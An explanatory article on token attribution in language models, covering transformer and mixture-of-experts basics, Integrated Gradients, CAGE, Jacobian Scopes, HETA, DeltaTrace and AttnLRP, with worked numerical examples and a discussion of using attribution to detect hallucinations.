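# Token attribution in language models and its use in detecting hallucination and unsafe behaviour

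## What token attribution measures

Token attribution is a family of techniques that score each token in a language model's input by how much it contributed to a chosen token in the output. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an attribution method returns five scores, one for each word of the prompt, and a reader would expect "France" to score high and "The" to score low. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), researchers first developed gradient-based attribution systematically for image classifiers. They now apply attribution to language models to explain single outputs and in the hope of catching false or harmful ones.

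Detectors of hallucination and unsafe behaviour can also use signals that take less computation than attribution. A model already produces many internal quantities as it runs, and some of them may correlate with false or harmful output without showing which part of the input led to it. Distinguishing these signals from attribution requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### From tokens to a next-token probability

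Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that stacks many similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. For instance, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token.

Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions: for every position it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and mixes in information from them in proportion. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, so that the vector at a position after layer $L$ is

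$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)} \right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a^{(\ell)}$ the attention update and $m^{(\ell)}$ the feed-forward update. The residual stream is the only channel through which these components communicate across layers and positions, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). Any influence of an early token on a later output has to travel along it.

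After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that only the final position has access to the whole input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

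This design complicates attribution in two ways. The tokens that the model has already written, its generated prefix, are also input, so credit for the tenth word of an answer must be split between the prompt and the nine words before it. Attention also mixes information between tokens in the early layers. Some layers later, the vector at the position of "France" also holds information about the preceding words, so a component that draws on that position may be using information about those words instead.

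### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in most or all layers with many smaller networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Raschka, in a running comparison of open model architectures, finds the design in many recent ones. A small component in each such layer, the router, decides which experts run. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the output of the layer as

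$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector entering the layer, $r(x)$ the router's scores (one per expert, also known as router logits) and $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$. If a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax over all four gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A layer that keeps the top two runs only those experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained has 64 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them per token, so it uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. Running it takes about as much computation as running a dense model with 1 billion parameters, but it needs enough memory for all 6.9 billion.

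Routing details differ between models, which matters to anyone using the router as a signal. The router in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) takes the softmax over the selected scores only, which would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 in the example above. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the same form and adds an optional term for shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and selects four experts per layer for each token, making 96 selections per token.

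Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 896 experts, of which 16 process each token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the model's router uses a sigmoid instead of softmax to map each expert's score to a value between 0 and 1, independently of the other experts. The router then adds a correction bias for each expert and selects the 16 with the highest sums. Li lists router bias among the controls that engineers use to spread work evenly over the experts. An expert may therefore run partly because of load management rather than the token's content.

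A routing signal is any quantity read from the router or the selected experts. Examples are the router logits, the number of times each expert ran, and the router entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The entropy is low when a few experts have most of the probability and high when the probabilities are nearly even. In the four-expert example, the entropy is 0.95 and the maximum is 1.39.

### Scores for a stated target

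*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as a function of a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features. The model maps $x$ to a single number $f(x)$, and the attribution method returns a vector $\phi(f, x)$ of $d$ scores that divides the credit for that number among the features. In a language model, the features are the input tokens, and the investigator chooses which number to use as the target. It may be the logit of one generated token, that token's log-probability, or the summed log-probability of a whole sentence. The scores depend on this choice. For example, the word "capital" may raise the logit of "Paris" a great deal but contribute little to the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", because it raises both logits.

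Many methods also need a baseline input $x'$, a neutral input such as all-zero embeddings, against which they compare the real one. Some then have the property of completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores add up exactly to the change in the target from the baseline to the real input. A different baseline gives different scores, and neither set is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

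The methods for language models fall into four families:

- Gradient methods compute how much the target would change with a tiny change in each token's embedding, and often multiply that rate by the embedding itself.
- Relevance propagation starts from the value of the target and passes it backwards through the network by rules that, in their strict form, keep the total constant from layer to layer.
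- Ablation removes or masks part of the input, runs the model again and records the change in the target.
- Attention methods take the weights that the attention steps computed during the ordinary run and treat them as scores.

The families differ in the computation and model access they require. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that users who see only a commercial model's text output cannot access its gradients or attention weights. Ablation does not require access to the model's internals, but removing tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 further runs. To save runs, the perturbation method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences and measures the drop in the log-probability of the generated tokens. Attention weights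 require almost no extra computation, but they do not directly measure causal influence, and *Jacobian Scopes* warns that they can mislead.

Causal influence is a stricter notion than attribution in general. Sarpong and Commey use "causal effect" only for the change in a prediction under an outside intervention on a feature, and they class all gradient methods as associational unless further assumptions hold. Ablation intervenes on the model's input, so it comes closest to a causal answer about the model, but it doesn't identify causes in the world that the text describes.

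Researchers also use the word "attribution" for tracing an output to training data, such as finding which training documents led the model to answer "Paris". That work concerns how the model got its parameters, whereas token attribution takes the parameters as given and is applied to one prompt. Token attribution also differs from the citations that a model writes into its own answer. A model generates a reference to "document 2" in the same way as any other text, and document 2 may support the answer even if it had no effect on what the model wrote.

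### Faithfulness and plausibility

A convincing attribution can be inaccurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

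Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights would not show what the model relied on. For detection, this means that an explanation can be a useful warning even when it is false as an account of how the model reached its output. They conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that the size and design of language models widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations.

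The usual check is therefore to run the model again. The table below gives made-up numbers for the five-token prompt "The capital of France is". The target is the logit of "Paris", which is 12.0 for the full prompt.

| Token removed | Logit of "Paris" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| capital | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| of | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| France | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| is | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose one attribution method gives its highest scores to "France" and "capital", and another to "is" and "The". A deletion test removes each method's top two tokens and runs the model again. Removing "France" and "capital" lowers the logit by 8.0, to 4.0, while removing "is" and "The" lowers it by only 1.3, to 10.7. The first method therefore better identified the tokens the output depended on, and this comparison doesn't require human judgement of which tokens look sensible.

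DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned this into a formula that they named comprehensiveness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

The first term is the model's probability for its predicted answer $j$ given the full input $x$, and the second is its probability for $j$ without the highlighted tokens $r$. A related measure, sufficiency, tests whether the highlighted tokens alone are enough to support the prediction.

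The table also shows a limit of any single list of scores. The separate drops for "France" and "capital" sum to 10.5, but removing both words lowers the logit by only 8.0, because part of each word's effect depends on the other word being present. Such lists rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. In real text, the contributions often depend on each other. Researchers also dispute how far to trust deletion tests, because a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

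### Two senses of hallucination

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucination, where output diverges from real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, where output drifts from the input or context. Faithfulness here is a property of the model's answer, whereas in attribution research it is a property of the attribution scores. Suppose a document says a museum opened in 1931, when it really opened in 1913. A model that reads the document and answers "1931" gives a false answer that the document supports, while a model that answers "1913" from memory gives a true answer that the document doesn't support.

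An older pair of terms divides hallucinations differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Usage varies, however, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucinations as failures to recall facts that the training data very probably contained. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Augenstein and colleagues in separating factuality, which is checked against an outside authority, from hallucination, which depends on whether the response matches the evidence that the model should have used. Because these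 definitions differ, a detector's reported success is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used to label the data.

### From scores to warnings

Attribution could help detect hallucinations if hallucinated words depend little on the supplied text. This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system places retrieved documents in the prompt and the model answers from them. A word in the answer that depends very little on the documents may be invented. This approach is much better suited to detecting unsupported content than false content, because an error copied from a document depends heavily on that document.

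Token attribution might also help investigators trace an unsafe output to particular tokens, such as an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. They could then remove the passage or look for the same text elsewhere.

These uses need different kinds of signal. For a 50-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, attribution can fill a table with 50 rows and at least 1,000 columns, where each score gives one input token's share in one output token. A warning system needs only 50 numbers, one for each output token, or a single number for the whole answer. One can always turn the table into warnings, for example by adding up the credit that each row gives to the retrieved documents, but one cannot recover the table from the warnings.

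Routing signals usually provide only a warning, without identifying the tokens responsible. At each position, the router scores experts for a vector in which attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens. Its choice shows which experts processed that mixture, but not which tokens led to the choice.

A detector is a classifier that turns internal signals into a warning. Researchers commonly grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms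 a working system would raise. It also does not show what the detector responds to. If most of the hallucinated answers in a test set concern obscure people, a detector that only registers obscure names can reach a high AUROC.

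## Integrated Gradients: scores from gradients

Gradient methods compute attribution scores from the derivatives of the target with respect to the input. A forward pass runs the model and produces the target. A backward pass then uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the target with respect to every number in the input embeddings. One pass in each direction covers the whole prompt, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each token.

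### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

The simplest score for feature $i$ is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the target would change if $x_i$ changed slightly. A token's embedding has thousands of numbers, so the method has to combine thousands of derivatives into one score for the token, for example by taking the length of the vector they form.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value, and for a token adds up the products over its embedding:

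$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model such as $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly the two terms of the sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this a reasonable starting point, because people who debug linear models routinely inspect those products. In neural networks, which are not linear, the scores can be too high or too low.

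The function $f = x_1 x_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 3). At that input, its derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 2. Input times gradient therefore gives scores of 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which total 12, twice the actual change. Each feature receives credit for the whole product because setting either one to zero makes the product zero.

The opposite error occurs with $f = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both methods give $x$ a score of 0, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the function by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to show that gradients violate a requirement they call sensitivity, which is that a feature must receive a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Language models have similar flat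 regions. When a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9999, small changes to the prompt hardly move that probability, so its gradient is close to zero for every token.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids both errors by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

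The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled. In the product example, the point at fraction $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ there is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the path, so the score for $x_1$ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ averages 1, so the score for $x_2$ is 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to 6. For $\min(x, 1)$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

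Both totals match the change in the function, as completeness requires. Integrated Gradients has this property by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points. With 20 equally spaced points ending at the input, the product example gives 3.15 for each feature, so the total is 5% too high. With 300 points, it gives 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the total within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with the change in the target and to add points if the two don't match.

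Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, and these passes must be repeated for every output token that is explained separately. Explaining each token of a 50-token answer with 100 points therefore takes 5,000 passes in each direction, compared with 50 for the plain gradient. Using the summed log-probability of the whole answer as the target reduces this to 100 passes in each direction, but gives one list of scores for the whole answer instead of one for each output token.

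### The path and the baseline

Many other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it gives equal scores to two features that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function. They argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves this symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves uniqueness again from other sets of axioms, one of which combines completeness with linearity, a symmetry condition and the rule that a feature with no effect on the function scores zero. Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function receive the same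 scores, however they are built.

The choice of axioms is open to dispute. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number along the whole path. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics splits the credit equally between the two features. It switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

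For text, they use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. No word has such an embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes this for models that write from left to right, because they never learned to treat a zero vector as missing information. Its own model is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. Unlike ordinary language models, it has an embedding that can stand for an absent word, because it learned during training what a mask means.

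There is some evidence that the unfamiliar inputs along the path make the scores worse. *Jacobian Scopes* compares gradient methods on two datasets and six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. It sets the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measures how far the log-probability of the correct word falls. Integrated Gradients with 20 points clearly beat input times gradient in one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, came within 0.01 of it in five and did worse in six, though it needed 20 times as many backward passes. The paper suggests that the cause may be the part of the path near the baseline, where gradients are distorted by attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of the attention whatever their content. Completeness does not prevent this problem, because scores can add up correctly even when they average over inputs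 on which the model behaves abnormally.

### What text generation changes

A classifier produces one output from one input, whereas a language model also takes the text it has already generated as input. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until the investigator states five choices, together called an "attribution contract": the output to explain, the features that can receive credit, how the model generates text, what stays fixed, and the score (the quantity the method divides among the features).

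In Nguyen's example, a model receives the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and writes "Le chien est noir". The table shows three contracts an investigator could adopt.

| Choice | Local next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Span-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of the French sentence |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The French sentence |
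| Output | "noir" | "noir" | The French sentence |
| Process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible features | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

On the same model, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est" under the local next-token contract, but to "black" under the prompt-conditioned contract. Tokens that the investigator holds fixed stay in the input, but their embeddings don't change along the path. Their baseline is their real embedding, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and so is their score.

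Both results are correct. "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely and requires the masculine "noir" rather than "noire", while "black" determines the colour. The mistake is to treat scores from the local contract as an account of the prompt's influence, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarises a document and inserts an invented fact. An investigator runs Integrated Gradients on the invented word, finds most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary, and concludes that the document had nothing to do with it. This doesn't follow, because the scores might be highest on a misleading passage in the document once the summary so far is held fixed. The remedy would then be different.

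The fallacy can also mislead hallucination detectors that look for words with little attribution to the supplied text. In fluent prose, the preceding words help predict almost every next word, including words that the supplied text supports well. A low share for that text may therefore reflect ordinary grammar rather than hallucination.

### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model of Muennighoff and colleagues, using 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, with a zero baseline, to the logit of each generated token and summed the absolute values of the scores.

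| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation, received the largest share of the credit even though they carry almost no content. Much of that share went to the marker at the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink. The model's own words received slightly more credit than the question. These proportions apply to short factual answers. In a long essay, the model's own words soon outnumber those in the question, and their share could be much higher.

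Holding the prefix fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without an eligible prefix had a rank correlation of 0.63, and on average just over half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five. Computing scores under the local contract and then deleting the prefix from the results therefore does not give the prompt-conditioned ranking.

Nguyen next kept the output token the same and changed only the score. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Such low agreement is surprising, because a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. The gradients explain it:

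$$\nabla \log p_v = \nabla z_v - \sum_u p_u \nabla z_u, \qquad \nabla p_v = p_v \, \nabla \log p_v$$

The logit $z_v$ measures only the chosen token, while the log-probability also falls when the logits of other tokens rise. A word that raises the logits of all the candidates together, such as "capital" in the earlier prompt about France, therefore adds little to the log-probability. The second formula multiplies every input token's gradient by the same number $p_v$, so at any single point the gradients of the probability and the log-probability rank the tokens identically. But $p_v$ changes along the path of Integrated Gradients, so points where it is high get more weight in the average for probability than for log-probability.

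Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, because the selected experts change along the path, which makes completeness fail on this model. The rankings still beat random orderings for 91% of the output tokens in deletion tests and for 78% in insertion tests, which restore tokens instead of removing them. Nguyen used one attribution method throughout, so the correlations may differ for other methods.

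### CAGE: passing credit back through generated tokens

Holding the prefix fixed leaves its contribution out of the results, but the model generated the prefix from the prompt. If a model solves an arithmetic problem in steps, its last line may depend mostly on the line before, which depended on the numbers in the question. Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traces these indirect dependencies.

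CAGE can use any existing attribution method. For each generated token, it uses the method to score every prompt token and every earlier generated token. These scores form a table with one row for each generated token and one column for each earlier token. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, so the scores in a row become shares that add up to 1. The table then defines a graph in which each generated token has weighted links to the tokens before it.

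Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model generates $g_1$ and then $g_2$. The shares in this made-up example are as follows.

| Token explained | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The usual approach, which the paper calls row attribution, reads off the direct shares for $g_2$. It finds $p_2$ three times as important as $p_1$. CAGE passes the 0.6 that belongs to $g_1$ back to the tokens behind it. The total for $p_1$ becomes 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, the total for $p_2$ becomes 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, and the order reverses. For a whole text, with the shares in a matrix $A$, one formula covers all routes:

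$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A$ holds the direct links, $A^2$ holds the routes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ holds the routes through two, and so on. The series ends because links run only from earlier tokens to later ones. To explain several output tokens together, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$.

The evaluation compared CAGE with row attribution for five underlying methods, including Integrated Gradients, using sentences instead of tokens. It replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The main tests used two models with 8 billion parameters, two measures, and two datasets: MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and a task of repeating some of the facts in a list. These combinations gave 40 comparisons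 of 500 examples each, and CAGE did better in all of them, by 11% on average and 30% at most. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic problems, by 16% on average and 37% at most, and in all 40 with smaller models on the first two datasets.

The effect is therefore consistent in direction, although the comparisons share examples and use closely related measures. Its size varies considerably. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method on Llama 3 8B, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) fell from 0.474 to 0.412 on MorehopQA but only from 0.299 to 0.290 on the fact lists. The paper's headline average gain of 40%, with a maximum of 134%, comes from a different test, which measured whether credit was spread evenly over the relevant sentences of arithmetic problems that also contained irrelevant ones. CAGE did better in 17 of that test's 20 comparisons.

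CAGE keeps its results stable partly by setting negative scores to zero, which discards the evidence that a word counted against an output. The paper defends this with a trial on 100 examples, in which unnormalised scores sometimes grew explosively as they passed through the graph. The full version did clearly better than the looser ones when the underlying method was sentence removal, but with a combination of attention and Integrated Gradients, the version without division by row sums did slightly better on one of the models.

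Dividing by the row sums makes every generated token distribute exactly one unit of credit over the prompt, even a token that the model produced almost entirely from its trained parameters. An invented word can therefore be detected only from how its credit is distributed, not from the total. For example, the credit may fall mostly on the question and hardly at all on the retrieved documents.

### Cheaper and costlier variants

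*Jacobian Scopes* goes back to a single backward pass and varies the target instead. Let $y$ be the model's final vector, from which it computes the logits, and $x_t$ the embedding of token $t$. The influence of the token is

$$\left\| v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\|_2$$

where the direction $v$ selects the property to explain. The Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises one chosen token's logit. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ would alter the whole probability distribution most. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, whose length controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

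In the comparison on six models, the best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 settings. The margins were often small. On Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the Fisher Scope scored −1.32 on the LAMBADA word-prediction dataset, against −1.28 for input times gradient and −0.26 for random tokens. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well without using the correct word, which suits open-ended text where many continuations are acceptable. The scores are lengths, so they cannot be negative and do not add up to a change in the target. They also describe only small changes around the actual input, so the Semantic Scope fails in the flat region of $\min(x, 1)$, as the plain gradient does.

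Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add computation to deal with flat regions. Their score for token $i$ is

$$M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The factor $M_i$ follows attention through the layers to estimate how much information from the token reaches the target position. $S_i$ measures curvature, using second derivatives of the target's log-probability. $I_i$ measures how far the predicted distribution moves when the token is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. The second derivative of $\min(x, 1)$ is also zero at $x = 2$, so in such cases the method has to rely on the masking term rather than curvature. Pramanik and colleagues report an extra running time of about 1.4 times and acknowledge that the method scales poorly to long texts.

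The HETA paper reports very large gains. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on one faithfulness measure, while the best competing method scored 2.05 and a method based on attention scored 0.41. The paper also reports alignment scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, which cannot be right as stated. It defines this score as the share of attribution on relevant tokens minus the share on a distracting passage, so the score cannot exceed 1. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a comparison by other researchers, found no such lead. It tested models that take both images and text, and on one insertion test HETA scored 0.684 and the attention method 0.681. The models and measures differ, but the contrast is a reason to treat the original margins with caution.

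*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps completeness without the long path. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, keeping the response the same. One backward pass then uses the slope between the two runs at each operation instead of the derivative at a single point. For $\min(x, 1)$ between 0 and 2, that slope is 0.5 and the score is 1. For a product, the method splits the joint effect equally, which gives 3 and 3 in the earlier example. The scores add up to the change in the response's log-probability. Their signs separate words that support the response from words that oppose it.

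On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best results of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, by one deletion measure. Integrated Gradients was not among the seven. DeltaTrace gains efficiency but loses implementation invariance, so its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, splitting each product's change equally between its two factors gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. Integrated Gradients gives each input a third in both cases.

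## AttnLRP: passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of attribution methods that divide the target among the input tokens by working back from the output one layer at a time. Like DeltaTrace, LRP replaces the derivative at some operations with another rule, but it runs the model only once and needs no second input for comparison. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the attention layers of transformers.

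### Conservation and the epsilon rule

LRP passes back a quantity known as relevance. At the output, the relevance equals the target, usually the logit $z_v$ of one token. Each step distributes a neuron's relevance among its inputs so that the total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_t R_t^{(0)} = \sum_t R_t^{(1)} = \cdots = \sum_t R_t^{(L)} = z_v$$

Here $R_t^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The values at layer 0 are the attribution scores of the input tokens.

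In a linear layer, neuron $j$ computes $u_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{u_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(u_j)} \, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −2, and no bias. The contributions are 6 and −2, so the output is 4. If the neuron has a relevance of 2 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the first input receives 2 × 6/4 = 3 and the second receives 2 × (−2)/4 = −1. These add up to 2, and the second is negative because that input lowered the output. With a bias of 1, the output is 5, the inputs receive 2.4 and −0.8, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.4.

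The small number $\varepsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5.9 give an output of 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ the rule would turn a relevance of 2 into 120 and −118. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 halves these to 60 and −59, which add up to 1, so half of the relevance is lost.

An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through unchanged. This is equivalent to using the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, LRP gives $x$ a score of 1, whereas the plain gradient gives 0.

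### Products, softmax and normalisation

Transformers contain three operations that these rules do not handle well. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that input times gradient fails to conserve relevance in transformers and traced the failure to the attention heads and the normalisation layers.

Products are hard to attribute when both factors depend on the text, as they do in attention. Attention computes its weights from products of query and key vectors, then multiplies those weights by value vectors. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor while holding the other constant gives each factor the full relevance, so the total doubles. The same error gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 6 each for the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3).

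*XAI for Transformers* avoids the doubling by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance to the values. A word that only affects where the model attends therefore receives no relevance. AttnLRP instead splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, which gives 3 and 3 in the example, as Integrated Gradients does. Achtibat and colleagues show that Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same split.

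The softmax function has a different problem. When all its inputs are zero, its outputs are equal positive numbers rather than zero, so part of the output belongs to no input. AttnLRP approximates the function by a straight line at the actual input and leaves the unexplained part with a hidden bias. If $x_i$ is an attention score, $p_i$ the resulting weight and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

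$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - p_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

Softmax turns attention scores of 2 and 1 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0. The first score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.54. The second receives 1 × (0 − 0.27) = −0.27, which is negative because raising that score would lower the first weight. Together the scores receive 0.27, and the remaining 0.73 goes to the hidden bias.

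Achtibat and colleagues count this share as preserved, but it never reaches a token, so the token scores generally do not add up to the logit. A hallucination detector that measures a retrieved document's relevance as a fraction of the logit would have to account for the missing part. Forcing all the relevance back onto the inputs is worse, because a score of exactly zero can then receive relevance, and the next rule divides by that zero. In a trial on Llama 2 7B, two such variants produced values as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's values stayed between −4 and 4.

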